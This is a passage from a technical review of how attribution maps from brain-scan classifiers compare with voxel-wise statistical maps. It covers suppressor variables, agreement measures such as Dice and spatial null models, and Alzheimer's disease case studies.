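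Ignoring small weights does not get rid of suppressors. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, one channel correlates with the diagnosis at 0.83 and the other has no real relationship with it, yet the best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. This raises the correlation between output and diagnosis to 0.92. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the general rule for one informative voxel and one suppressor. If the noise in them has standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $c$, then

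$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}$$

The suppressor gets no weight if the noise is uncorrelated, and more weight than the informative voxel if $|c|\,\sigma_1$ exceeds $\sigma_2$.

Haufe and colleagues also simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels each, in which a large distractor partly overlapped the signal, and correlated each map with the signal's true location. The correlation was 0.44 for the weights of a plain logistic regression, 0.76 with a penalty on large weights, and 0.65 with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. For the activation patterns of all these models, it was between 0.96 and 0.99. The false weights on the distractor were so stable across datasets that they would have passed a significance test. Testing whether an attribution is consistent across people, as Thomas and colleagues did, therefore doesn't screen out suppressors.

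### Is highlighting a suppressor a mistake?

Most attribution methods have the same problem. In 2023, Wilming and colleagues worked out the exact attributions for the two-voxel model. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and several perturbation methods give the suppressor a non-zero score. SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide the output among the inputs, does too. Pixel flipping, a common test of faithfulness, removes inputs and measures how much worse the prediction gets. It also gives the suppressor a non-zero score, because the model uses the suppressor and predicts less well without it.

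Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) ran an earlier experiment, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, on images of 8 × 8 pixels. The class signal was in the upper-left and lower-left corners, and a distractor was in the upper-left and upper-right. LRP gave more importance to the upper-right corner, which contained no signal, than to the lower-left, which contained signal without the distractor. The researchers then measured how often each method ranked an informative pixel above an uninformative one. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, did so about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Activation patterns came close to 100% when the signal was strong.

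Wilming and colleagues argue that a method should count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. In their example, the normal level of a blood marker differs between men and women. A model can diagnose a disease more accurately by subtracting the normal level for each sex, even if the disease is equally common in both. A doctor who sees that sex influenced the diagnosis might wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of the disease. Sex is a suppressor here, meaning a feature that improves the prediction without being associated with the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that experts can't easily use such attributions to check a model, because a suppressor may look like an error even when the model is working well.

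Weichwald and colleagues instead regard the ability to find context as a strength of predictive models, and blame careless interpretation for the mistakes. The disagreement seems to be mostly about the map's purpose. An attribution map must include a suppressor to describe the network fully, but readers who treat that map as a map of damage will be misled about the disease.

None of this shows how often suppressors matter in real scans. They may not dominate, since *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (Siegel, Cole and colleagues, 2025) found that SmoothGrad, a gradient method, was consistently accurate in UK Biobank tests with a known true location.

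### Voxels with unequal noise

Two maps can also rank voxels differently when every voxel is both associated and useful. Suppose two voxels carry the same signal, again +1 in patients and −1 in controls, but have independent noise, with a variance of 1 in the first and 9 in the second. The second voxel might be noisier because it lies on a fold that is hard to align.

The average difference between patients and controls is 2 at both voxels. A statistical test divides it by the standard deviation, giving standardised differences of 2 and 0.67, a ratio of 3 to 1. The best linear classifier divides the difference by the variance instead, so its weights are in the ratio 9 to 1. The activation pattern ignores the noise altogether:

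$$\begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 1 & 10\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}9\\ 1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19\\ 19\end{pmatrix}$$

These are three correct maps of the same data. The pattern shows that the disease changes both voxels equally, the t-values show how clearly a study can detect each change, and the weights show how much a predictor should rely on each voxel.

A larger sample raises the expected t-values but leaves the best weights at 9 to 1. With 50 patients and 50 controls, the expected t-values are about 10 and 3.3, so only the first voxel would pass the strict correction for 100,000 tests. With 200 in each group, they are about 20 and 6.7, and both voxels would pass. A larger study could therefore make a statistical map spread into regions that are still faint on an attribution map, without any change in the network.

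The simulation by Haufe and colleagues shows the opposite risk. Their voxel-wise correlation map missed much of the corner where the distractor overlapped with the signal, although the signal was equally strong in both corners. The map scored 0.87, lower than the voxel-wise covariance and the activation patterns. A t-value is a function of the correlation, so a statistical map can understate the signal in the same way wherever noise is high.

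### Voxels that carry the same information

If two voxels are exact copies, $x_1 = x_2$, then a model with weights $(a,\,1-a)$ gives the same output for any value of $a$:

$$a\,x_1 + (1-a)\,x_2 = x_1$$

If two voxels are exact copies of each other, a model's weights on them could be (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) or even (5, −4). These models are equally accurate, so the data can't determine which one is right. The statistical map gives both voxels the same value. The activation pattern does too, however the weights are split, because both voxels have the same covariance with the model's output.

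The training procedure determines the split instead. Penalising the squares of the weights favours (0.5, 0.5). Without a penalty, plain gradient descent on a linear model gives the two weights identical updates at every step, so any difference between their random starting values remains. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) notes that a voxel may get zero weight when other voxels suffice, especially under a penalty that encourages zeros. Exact copies also show a limit of Weichwald and colleagues' definition of usefulness. Neither copy is useful by that definition, since the other can replace it, yet the model has to use at least one.

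Neighbouring voxels in a brain scan resemble each other, particularly after blurring, and so do matching structures on the left and right. A network that can detect a disease from either hippocampus may therefore rely mainly on one. This could explain some of the lopsided attribution maps that Chattopadhyay and colleagues found for conditions that do not affect one side more than the other, though their result does not rule out other explanations.

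In *Improving clinical interpretability of linear neuroimaging models through feature whitening*, Petiton, Grigis and colleagues (2026) address this before training by removing the correlation within anatomically chosen pairs of brain regions, while keeping all the information in the data. They report that the weights became easier to interpret and the predictions stayed as good. The weights and the activation pattern would be proportional if all regions were uncorrelated and had the same variance. Decorrelating pairs brings the data closer to that condition, but correlations between different pairs can remain.

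### Voxels that matter only in combination

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ record whether the left and right sides of a structure are larger (+1) or smaller (−1) than average, with each combination equally common. Suppose that people have a phenotype exactly when the two sides match:

$$s = x_1 x_2$$

Half the people with the phenotype have a large left side and half have a small one, and the same is true of people without it. Neither voxel shows a group difference, however many people a study scans, and a linear model that uses both does no better than chance. A network with just two rectified linear units can classify every case correctly by computing $f = |x_1 + x_2| - 1$, which equals 1 when the sides match and −1 when they differ.

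With an average control as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives each of the two voxels an attribution of 1 in everyone who has the phenotype. The attribution map then highlights both, while the statistical map is blank. Unlike the suppressor, both voxels help define the phenotype.

Wilming and colleagues' definition of importance would exclude both voxels, since neither is associated with the phenotype by itself. They acknowledged in 2023 that interactions need a clearer definition, and *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) counts features of this kind as important by construction. The causal rules of Weichwald and colleagues don't cover this case either, because they assume that dependencies never cancel exactly. Real interactions are unlikely to cancel exactly. A weak association that becomes much stronger in combination with another region seems more plausible, and would produce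 a faint spot on the statistical map and a bright one on the attribution map.

### The agreement built into averaged maps

Some of the agreement between maps does not come from the network at all. In a linear model, the gradient at voxel $v$ is $w_v$ everywhere on the path that Integrated Gradients follows. With the mean control value $m_v$ as the baseline, the attribution for patient $i$ is therefore $w_v\,(x_v^{(i)} - m_v)$, and averaging over $n$ patients gives the familiar product of weight and group difference:

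$$\bar A_v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_v\,(x_v^{(i)} - m_v) = w_v\,(\bar x_v - m_v)$$

Here $\bar x_v$ is the patients' mean. DeepLift gives the same result for a linear model, and so does DeepLift SHAP if the baselines are the individual controls.

This formula removes suppressors. In the earlier example, $x_2$ has a weight of −1 but the same average in patients and controls, so its averaged attribution is zero. However, the map agrees with the group difference even if the weights are meaningless. If the weights and the group differences were independent random draws from normal distributions centred on zero, the absolute sizes of the averaged attributions would still correlate with the absolute group differences at about 0.62 across voxels. A correlation of zero is therefore the wrong benchmark, and repeating the comparison with shuffled weights would give a fairer one.

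Taking absolute values person by person changes the result to

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_v|\,|x_v^{(i)} - m_v|$$

This depends on both the average difference and how much patients vary around the control mean. In the suppressor example, the hippocampal voxel now gets about 2.0 and the healthy voxel 0.8. If brightness were three times as variable, the values would be 2.9 and 2.4. The maps in the 8 × 8 experiment were also averages of absolute values, so positive and negative attributions to the distractor could not cancel.

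In a nonlinear network the gradient differs from person to person. If $g_v^{(i)}$ is the average gradient along patient $i$'s path, then

$$\bar A_v = \bar g_v\,(\bar x_v - m_v) + \mathrm{Cov}(g_v, x_v)$$

with the covariance taken across patients. The first term is the same as before. The second lets a voxel with no group difference appear on the averaged map, and it accounts for the whole attribution in the interaction example.

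The table gives the values for the two voxels in each case. The values for the exact copies are based on an assumed group difference of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 within each group.

| Case | Standardised difference | Weights | Activation pattern | Averaged attribution, control baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressor | 2, 0 | 1, −1 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Unequal noise | 2, 0.67 | 9, 1 | 1, 1 | 18, 2 |
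| Exact copies | 2, 2 | $a$, $1-a$ | 1, 1 | $2a$, $2(1-a)$ |
| Interaction | 0, 0 | no single set | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

### From linear patterns to deep networks

Researchers now widely convert the weights of linear models into activation patterns. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, for example, does this for recordings of the brain's magnetic fields, because the raw weights can include sources that only cancel noise. But the conversion can make a model's map agree with a voxel-wise map for purely algebraic reasons. Haufe and colleagues proved that for ordinary least-squares regression, and for the closely related linear discriminant analysis, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each voxel and the phenotype. A simple voxel-wise analysis would give the same map without a predictive model.

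The covariance between a voxel and a model's output is easy to compute for a deep network too. *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results* points out how this differs from an ordinary univariate map, which uses a person's actual age rather than the predicted one. If $y$ is the actual phenotype, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_v, f) = \mathrm{Cov}(x_v, y) - \mathrm{Cov}(x_v,\, y - f)$$

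The last term depends only on the prediction errors, so it is small when the predictions are accurate. The pattern of a very accurate network must therefore resemble the univariate map, whichever voxels the network uses. Two very accurate networks that predict a disease from opposite sides of the brain could have almost identical patterns. As the table shows, this kind of pattern is blank for a pure interaction.

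Haufe and colleagues expected an exact conversion for nonlinear models to exist only in very special cases. PatternNet, one attempt to get around this, estimates a pattern for every unit in the network and passes these patterns, instead of the weights, back through the layers. It worked well on the linear 8 × 8 images, but its maps for single images barely resembled those images, which suggests that the maps mostly reflected the training data as a whole. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen note in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) that PatternNet does less well on nonlinear problems with suppressors.

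Gjølbye and colleagues' own method, PatternLocal, computes a separate pattern around each scan. It first fits a linear model to the network's behaviour near that scan, for example with LIME, which hides random combinations of image regions and records how the output changes. It then applies this linear model to real training examples, giving more weight to those that resemble the scan, and computes the covariance between each input and the linear model's output. They use that output rather than the true label because a pattern computed from the label would describe the task instead of the network.

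They illustrate the method with three inputs that combine an interaction and a suppressor:

$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d$$

The label is the sign of $s_1 s_2$, and the best classifier computes $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$. For a person with $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = -1$, the slopes for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are −1, 2 and 3, so a gradient map gives the highest value to the suppressor, $x_3$. PatternLocal gives values proportional to −1, 2 and 0, which removes the suppressor and keeps both parts of the interaction. A single pattern for the whole dataset would miss the interaction.

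However, that calculation uses covariances from the whole population, while the method favours examples close to the scan. With normally distributed data, the inputs become less correlated within the neighbourhood as it shrinks, so the pattern approaches the original slopes and the suppressor reappears in the map. The neighbourhood has to be small enough for a linear model to describe the network, but large enough to preserve the correlations in the noise.

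In tests with artificial lesions on two-dimensional MRI slices, PatternLocal's maps appeared to match the lesions better than LIME's in the examples shown. The match was imperfect because the method scored patches of the image, not single pixels. Grouping pixels reduces the number of training examples the method needs, which would matter even more for a three-dimensional scan with millions of voxels. The method also assumes that the same position means roughly the same thing in every image. Aligned brain scans fit this assumption better than ordinary photographs do, but Gjølbye and colleagues still advise treating the maps as suggestive rather than definitive.

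## How agreement between two brain maps is measured

Once an attribution map and a statistical map are aligned to the same template, a single number can summarise how well they agree. Whether that number indicates strong agreement depends on the measure, how the researchers smoothed and thresholded the maps, and the score expected for two unrelated maps.

### Overlap between marked regions

Dice overlap compares two yes-or-no maps. Researchers choose a threshold for each map and mark the voxels above it. If $A$ is the set of voxels marked on the attribution map and $S$ is the set marked on the reference map, then

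$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A\cap S|}{|A|+|S|}$$

Suppose the reference covers 5% of the brain. The table gives the Dice overlap, precision and recall for four attribution maps. Precision is the share of the attribution map that lies inside the reference, and recall is the share of the reference that the attribution map covers.

| Attribution map | Precision | Recall | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random 5% of the brain | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
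| A quarter of the reference and nothing else | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 30% of the brain, including the whole reference | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| The whole brain | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The map that covers only a quarter of the reference misses most of the affected tissue. The map that covers 30% of the brain includes all of it, but five-sixths of its voxels are false positives. The Dice values are similar despite these opposite errors because Dice is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and can't show which of the two is low.

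Low recall may not be a fault. Clark and colleagues point out that a network may use only part of the informative region, and that a map of just that part is equally correct. One of their measures is therefore the share of all attribution that falls inside the reference. In the example, a uniform map would score 0.05. This measure ignores omissions, so a map with all its attribution in one voxel of the reference gets the maximum score of 1. It also needs unsigned values, because with +6 inside the reference and −5 outside, the total is 1 and the "share" inside is 6.

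The Dice expected by chance depends on the size of both regions. If the reference covers a fraction $p$ of the brain and a random map covers a fraction $q$, the expected value is about $2pq/(p+q)$, which is 0.05 when both cover 5% and 0.5 when both cover half the brain. A Dice of 0.5 is therefore strong agreement when the reference is small, but no better than chance when the reference and the map each cover half the brain. A statistical map from tens of thousands of people might cover that much.

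Dice also doesn't measure how close a miss is. If the reference is a strip 10 mm wide and the attribution map shows the same strip 10 mm to one side, Dice is 0, as it would be if the strip were at the other end of the brain. Clark and colleagues also used the earth mover's distance, the average distance attribution would have to move to match the reference. They divided it by the largest possible distance and subtracted the result from 1. If the largest distance is 170 mm, the displaced strip scores 0.94, so even clear errors can get high scores.

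### Measures without a fixed threshold

Attribution scores usually have no significance level, so any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Misic (2025) writes in *The splendour of unthresholded brain maps* that a strict threshold can make a smooth pattern look like a few isolated regions.

One solution is to try every threshold. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the share of the rest of the brain that the map wrongly marks. The area under the curve is the probability that a random voxel inside the reference scores higher than a random voxel outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. This area can be misleading when the reference is small. Suppose the highest-scoring 9.5% of the brain lies entirely outside the reference, and the next 5% is the reference itself. The ROC area is still 0.90, because the reference outscores 90% of the other voxels. The area under the precision-recall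 curve is only about 0.20, against 0.05 for guessing. Wang and colleagues found that the ROC area was useless for choosing how much to blur their attribution maps, since it kept rising with more blurring. Precision-recall curves led to about the same choice as Dice.

Voxel-wise correlation compares the two maps' values voxel by voxel. It ignores differences in overall scale, but a few extreme voxels can dominate it, and it depends on which voxels the researchers include. Suppose two maps are uncorrelated inside the brain, where each has a mean and standard deviation of 1, and both are zero outside it. If the brain fills a quarter of the image, the correlation is 0.43 over the whole image but zero within the brain.

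Correlation also misses relationships that aren't linear. A network might use both voxels where the statistical effect is strongly positive and voxels where it is strongly negative. If its attributions are unsigned, the two groups can cancel and leave a correlation near zero. Thomas and colleagues chose mutual information for this reason. For attribution values $a$ and statistical values $s$, it is

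$$I(A;S)=\sum_{a,s} p(a,s)\,\log\frac{p(a,s)}{p(a)\,p(s)}$$

where $p(a,s)$ is the share of voxels with that pair of values. It is zero only if knowing one value gives no information about the other. But mutual information ignores direction. A map that is brightest exactly where the effect is weakest can score as high as one that is brightest where the effect is strongest.

These measures can give different results for the same maps. In *Anatomic Interpretability in Neuroimage Deep Learning*, Guo, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024) trained a brain-age network on scans in which they had enlarged the ventricles in proportion to age, then compared attribution maps with the altered area. Integrated Gradients scored higher than a gradient map restricted to the brain by 87% on correlation, 0.4% on Dice and 0.04% on normalised mutual information. They concluded that mutual information hardly separates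 the methods. Their scale may understate the difference, because it starts at 1 instead of 0. A rise from 1.0010 to 1.0014 is only 0.04%, but the amount above the minimum grows by 40%.

Researchers can also average each map within the regions of a brain atlas and compare how the two maps rank the regions. This tolerates small misalignments, but it hides where in a region the signal lies. The ranking also depends on whether they use averages or totals. A hippocampus of 4,000 voxels with an average attribution of 3 ranks above a 20,000-voxel region with an average of 1 when regions are ranked by average. It ranks below that region by total (12,000 against 20,000). If each map's top 10 of 100 regions were chosen at random, the two lists would share one region on average.

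### Why smooth maps match by chance

The correlation between two unrelated maps of $N$ independent voxels has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{N}$. Neighbouring voxels have similar values, however, so a map of 100,000 voxels may contain the equivalent of only 100 independent patches. The standard deviation is then about 0.1, and unrelated maps will often correlate at 0.1 or more. Treating all 100,000 voxels as independent would give a standard deviation of about 0.003, which would make a correlation of 0.01 look significant.

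The fair comparison is with random maps that are as smooth as the real one. Researchers generate perhaps 1,000 of these, score each against the other map, and count how many do at least as well as the real map. There are several ways to make such spatial null models:

- The spin test projects the cortex onto a sphere, rotates one map by a random angle and projects it back. The pattern stays intact but lands in the wrong place.
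- BrainSMASH shuffles the values across the brain, then blurs and rescales them until the new map has nearly the same variogram as the original. A variogram shows how much two points typically differ at each distance.
- Eigenstrapping splits a map into wave-like patterns that fit the shape of the brain, from coarse to fine. It randomly mixes patterns of similar wavelength and adds them back together.

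Koussis, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation*, introduced eigenstrapping and compared it with the spin test and BrainSMASH on pairs of unrelated simulated maps. A test at p < 0.05 should give a false positive in 5% of such pairs. For the smoothest maps, the rate was 5.2% for eigenstrapping, 12.3% for the spin test and 36.3% for BrainSMASH. The spin test's rate is too high partly because projecting the folded cortex onto a sphere distorts distances. Bazinet, Liu and Misic (2025), in *The effect of spherical projection on spin tests for brain maps*, found that discarding the most distorted rotations reduced false positives.

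The spin test also doesn't work for structures beneath the cortex or for three-dimensional images, which is a serious limitation when the hippocampus is the main region of interest. BrainSMASH and eigenstrapping can handle both. For maps that compare two groups, researchers can also shuffle the group labels and recompute the statistical map each time, which should keep the smoothness of real anatomy without having to model it. *Regional sex differences in human cortical anatomy vary in their morphometric bases* used 10,000 such shuffles alongside the spin test.

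Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying and extending permutation tests on brain map correspondence through mixed-effects modeling*, argue that spatial nulls are often too strict because real brain maps are smoother in some places than in others. They instead resample people with replacement, recompute both average maps, and check whether the confidence interval for the correlation excludes zero. In 900 people, the average maps of cortical thickness and of the depth of the brain's folds correlated at 0.127 across 180 regions of the left hemisphere. The spin test gave p = 0.21, but the confidence interval from resampling was 0.123 to 0.131.

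Both results can be right. Resampling shows that the correlation would stay close to 0.127 with other people from the same population, while the spin test shows that unrelated smooth maps often correlate that strongly. Unrelated maps rarely have a correlation of exactly zero, so with enough people, resampling will indicate "agreement" between almost any pair. Wang, Peng and colleagues accept this and count such correlations as real. For an attribution map, the spatial null seems more useful, since the question is whether the network's map matches the phenotype better than an arbitrary smooth map does.

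### Choosing the settings that give the best score

Some blurring of an attribution map is reasonable because the reference map is also blurred. But choosing the blur and threshold that maximise overlap with the reference inflates the score. At the lowest threshold, pure noise marks the whole brain and scores 0.10 in the example above, twice the score of a random 5% map. Blurring can also raise the score of noise by merging it into large blobs, one of which may happen to cover the reference.

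Suppose chance scores average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.03. A single attempt scores above 0.15 about 5% of the time, but the best of ten independent attempts does so about 39% of the time. Neighbouring settings give similar maps, so the inflation is smaller than the number of settings suggests, but it can still be substantial. Wang and colleagues kept the best of 850 combinations of settings for each attribution method. They had a reason to search, since they didn't know how much smoothing the meta-analysis contained.

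Searching for the settings that give the best score is fair if each null map goes through the same search and its best score is kept. The settings can also be fixed on separate data, as Gjølbye and colleagues did with a validation set before their final scoring. If there is only one reference map, using data from different people is not quite enough, because the settings may still suit the shape of that reference. Choosing them on a different phenotype would be a stricter test.

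The search can also change which method scores highest, because scattered maps gain more from blurring than compact ones. But a single fixed setting may also suit one method better than another.

### Two simple controls

Spatial nulls preserve a map's smoothness but move its pattern away from the anatomy. A real attribution map might therefore agree with a statistical map more than the nulls do simply because it follows the edges of the ventricles and the folds of the cortex, where many statistical maps have strong effects. Two controls test for this.

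The first control is an edge map, which can be computed without a network. A Sobel filter measures how sharply brightness changes at each voxel, and researchers can average, blur and threshold its output in the same way as attribution maps. Clark and colleagues compared 16 attribution methods with two edge filters, random values and the image itself, and found that popular methods often did no better than edges or random values. Edge maps are harder to beat when the true region has sharp borders. Gjølbye and colleagues found that edge maps scored well on such shapes but failed on artificial brain lesions without sharp edges.

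The other control is a network with the same architecture but random weights. It has learned nothing about the phenotype, so any agreement between its attribution map and the statistical map must come from the scans, the architecture or the attribution method. This control is particularly useful for Integrated Gradients with an average-control baseline, which builds the group difference into the map. If the untrained network's map scores 0.35 and the trained network's map scores 0.40, most of the agreement did not require training. Thomas and colleagues also used networks trained on shuffled labels, which have adapted to real scans but can't have learned a genuine link with the phenotype.

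### Agreement across space and across people

All the measures so far test whether two maps are high in the same places. A different question is whether the relevance of a region, meaning its attribution score, varies with anatomy from person to person. For region $r$, researchers can correlate relevance $A_r^{(i)}$ with a measurement $x_r^{(i)}$, such as volume, across people $i$. The answers to the two questions can be completely different, as in this invented example:

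| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue loss, hippocampus | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Tissue loss, frontal lobe | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Network A, hippocampus | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Network A, frontal lobe | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Network B, hippocampus | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Network B, frontal lobe | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

Network A agrees with the anatomy across space because its average relevance and the average tissue loss are both higher in the hippocampus. Within each region, however, its relevance is lower in people with more tissue loss. Network B ranks the regions in reverse order, but within each region its relevance correlates perfectly with tissue loss across people.

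The simple permutation-based intermodal correspondence (SPICE) test checks whether agreement between maps is specific to individuals. It correlates each person's two maps across the brain, averages the results, and repeats this after randomly pairing one person's first map with another person's second. If the true pairs match no better than the random ones, the agreement comes only from features that everyone shares. In the data on cortical thickness and folding, SPICE gave p = 0.001 for the same 180 regions where the spin test was not significant. Wang, Peng and colleagues showed that SPICE cannot detect shifts that affect the whole brain equally, such as higher relevance everywhere in people with a thinner cortex, because a correlation across voxels removes each map's average.

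Agreement across people can also arise without any learning. In a linear model, Integrated Gradients multiplies a voxel's weight by the difference between the person's voxel value and the baseline. Across people, the attribution therefore has a correlation of exactly +1 or −1 with the voxel's value, even if the weight is tiny and random, as long as it isn't zero. This comparison therefore also needs an untrained network as a control. Researchers studying brain age also need to adjust for age, because relevance and tissue volume may both change with age even if they are unrelated among people of the same age.

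## Alzheimer's disease and related pathologies: the direct comparisons

Attribution maps should match statistical maps more easily for Alzheimer's disease than for most other conditions. The brain shrinkage is large, many VBM studies have mapped it, and networks can recognise the disease from a single scan almost 90% of the time. Early studies compared attribution maps with a list of regions known to shrink. Later ones used a meta-analysis map, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues ran VBM on many of the people whose scans they used for their network.

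### Relevance and volume in the hippocampus

Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, trained a network on ADNI scans to separate people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy controls. It classified 88% of the test scans correctly. They then made two attribution maps of each test scan, one with LRP and one with guided backpropagation, and summed the values within each region of a brain atlas. They compared these sums with the regions that earlier research had linked to the disease.

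Large regions had the most total relevance because they had more voxels, so Böhle and colleagues also calculated the relevance per voxel and the "gain", a region's relevance in patients divided by its relevance in controls. The gain was highest in the transverse temporal gyrus, hippocampus, planum temporale and amygdala. All of these are in the temporal lobe, where researchers expect to find damage, and the hippocampus and amygdala do shrink early. But the transverse temporal gyrus contains the primary auditory cortex, which Alzheimer's disease usually affects late, and it counts as a match only because the reference, "the temporal lobe", is so broad.

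Across correctly classified patients, LRP relevance in the hippocampus correlated with hippocampal volume at −0.56, so patients with smaller hippocampi tended to have more relevance there. The correlation for guided backpropagation was 0.10, which was not significant. Both sets of maps came from the same network, so the difference must come from the attribution methods. The LRP correlation weakened to −0.36 when β, a parameter of the LRP rule, rose from 0 to 1.

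Dyrba, Hanzig and colleagues (2021), in *Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps*, found a much stronger correlation of −0.87 in 474 people from a German study whose scans were not used in training. But Böhle and colleagues looked only at patients, while Dyrba and colleagues pooled patients, people with mild cognitive impairment and controls. Pooling strengthens the correlation because controls tend to have both large hippocampi and little relevance.

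Some of the −0.87 correlation may also be automatic. The network's input was a map of grey-matter volume, and Dyrba and colleagues summed volume and relevance over the same hippocampal mask, so the volume was essentially the total of the network's inputs in that region. But a purely automatic correlation should be about the same in every network, and the observed correlation ranged from −0.44 to −0.88 across ten networks trained on overlapping parts of the data, so training evidently matters. Hippocampal volume also correlated with relevance summed over the whole brain, at −0.62, so part of the link probably reflects a higher overall disease score.

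Dyrba and colleagues used the same ten networks to test whether more accurate networks rely more on the expected regions. Networks with a stronger link between hippocampal relevance and volume tended to be better at separating mild cognitive impairment from normal ageing (r = 0.61, p = 0.059). The idea still seems plausible, but this is weak evidence for it. With only ten networks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.90. The networks also shared most of their training scans and performed almost equally well, with a standard deviation of 0.017 in ROC area on the German sample.

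In the German sample, hippocampal volume alone separated patients with Alzheimer's disease from controls nearly as well as the network did, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.943 against 0.953. The network therefore probably used the hippocampus or something closely related to it.

Dyrba and colleagues judged by eye that their average relevance maps were very similar to VBM maps. The highest values were in the hippocampus, amygdala, thalamus, middle temporal gyrus, and middle and posterior cingulate cortex. Their preprocessing probably contributed to the similarity, because it gave the network much the same data that a VBM analysis would use. The inputs were aligned, modulated grey-matter maps from which they had removed the linear effects of age, sex, head size and scanner strength at every voxel.

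They also simulated damage in one healthy person's scan by halving the grey matter inside a 30 mm wide cube, which they moved around the brain. The strongest responses formed rings around the important regions, because relevance was highest when the cube just touched them. The network seems to respond to thinning, so the place that affects it most can be beside a structure instead of at its centre.

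*Positron emission tomography* (PET) can show tau directly, using a radioactive tracer that binds to the protein. *Deep learning detection of informative features in tau PET* makes a similar visual comparison between a network's relevance map and a voxel-wise map of the difference between patients and controls, with family-wise correction at p < 0.05. The network's most relevant regions included the hippocampus, parahippocampal gyrus, thalamus and fusiform gyrus, and the statistical map showed higher tau in similar places.

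Munroe and colleagues note that studies using LRP and guided backpropagation consistently highlighted the hippocampi and other parts of the temporal lobe. This consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because both ADNI studies in their list have 344 participants and so probably used the same people. Dyrba and colleagues also trained on ADNI.

### Overlap with a meta-analysis map

Wang and colleagues measured the agreement numerically instead of judging it by eye. They used the grey matter from 502 ADNI scans, 250 from patients and 252 from controls. The best of their five network designs classified 87% of people correctly, compared with 81% for a linear support vector machine (SVM), which adds up the voxel values after multiplying each by its own weight. The reference was the ALE map introduced earlier, which is based on 773 reported peaks. That map was independent of ADNI, so the overlap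 can't come from using the same people twice.

The best Dice overlap with the reference was 0.55 for Integrated Gradients, 0.54 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.50 for LRP. The SVM weights reached 0.48.

If two maps are the same size, a Dice of 0.55 means 55% of each lies inside the other. This is probably well above what a map with no structure could score. A map that marked the whole brain would score 0.55 only if the reference map covered 38% of the brain, and a map of where published peaks converge probably covers much less. Wang and colleagues therefore have reasonable evidence that their network's attributions were concentrated in roughly the right parts of the brain.

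The scores are probably inflated, because each is the best of the 850 combinations of blur and threshold that Wang and colleagues tried. The search also makes the ranking doubtful. Integrated Gradients scored only 0.01 higher than Guided Grad-CAM, and LRP only 0.02 higher than the SVM weights, so a different reference map or sample of patients could easily reverse either order.

Raw SVM weights are also a weak comparator, since a voxel can get a large weight for cancelling noise. In the journal version (*NeuroImage*, 2023), Wang and colleagues instead compared the network's maps with SVM activation patterns. They again found that all three attribution methods did better than the SVM and that Integrated Gradients did best. *Quantifying Deep Learning Interpretability in Alzheimer's Disease Research*, a conference abstract (Wang, Honnorat and colleagues, 2025), reports a Dice of 0.363 for the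 activation patterns and the same values as in 2022 for the three network maps.

So the SVM's score fell after a switch that should have made the comparison fairer, since activation patterns matched the true location of the signal far better than weights did in simulations by Haufe and colleagues. The reference map may explain the drop. For a disease classifier, the activation pattern should look roughly like the raw difference in grey matter between patients and controls, which is widespread in Alzheimer's disease. An ALE map marks only the places where reported peaks cluster, so a broad map of real shrinkage can score worse against it than a map concentrated on a few strong regions. The activation patterns also may not have gone through the same search, since the abstract gives no blur or threshold for them.

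Wang and colleagues suggest that deep networks produce more meaningful representations than linear models. The Dice values don't establish this, because a map may score higher partly for being compact. Running an ordinary VBM map of the same 502 scans through the same 850 settings would provide a useful benchmark. If VBM also scored about 0.36, the network's 0.55 could hardly mean that it had located the shrinkage in those scans better than VBM. More likely, the reference favours focal maps. If VBM scored 0.7, the network would look like an incomplete substitute for it.

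The restriction to grey matter may also have raised the overlap. Methods that multiply by the input give zero to any voxel with no grey matter, and the reference comes from studies of grey matter. Both maps therefore leave out the ventricles and much of the white matter, whatever the network learned. Wang and colleagues also tested their methods on synthetic changes in the hippocampus, which did not require a literature map.

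### How much overlap is possible without learning dementia

Leonardsen, Persson and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison and added controls to test how much of the agreement depends on training. They collected scans of 854 people with dementia and an equal number of healthy people matched for age, sex and scanning site. Their networks classified 85% of people correctly. They averaged the LRP maps of the correctly classified patients, keeping only the positive relevance, and compared the result with an ALE map they made from published studies. Their literature search covered Lewy body dementia as well as Alzheimer's disease, so this reference is broader than the one Wang and colleagues used.

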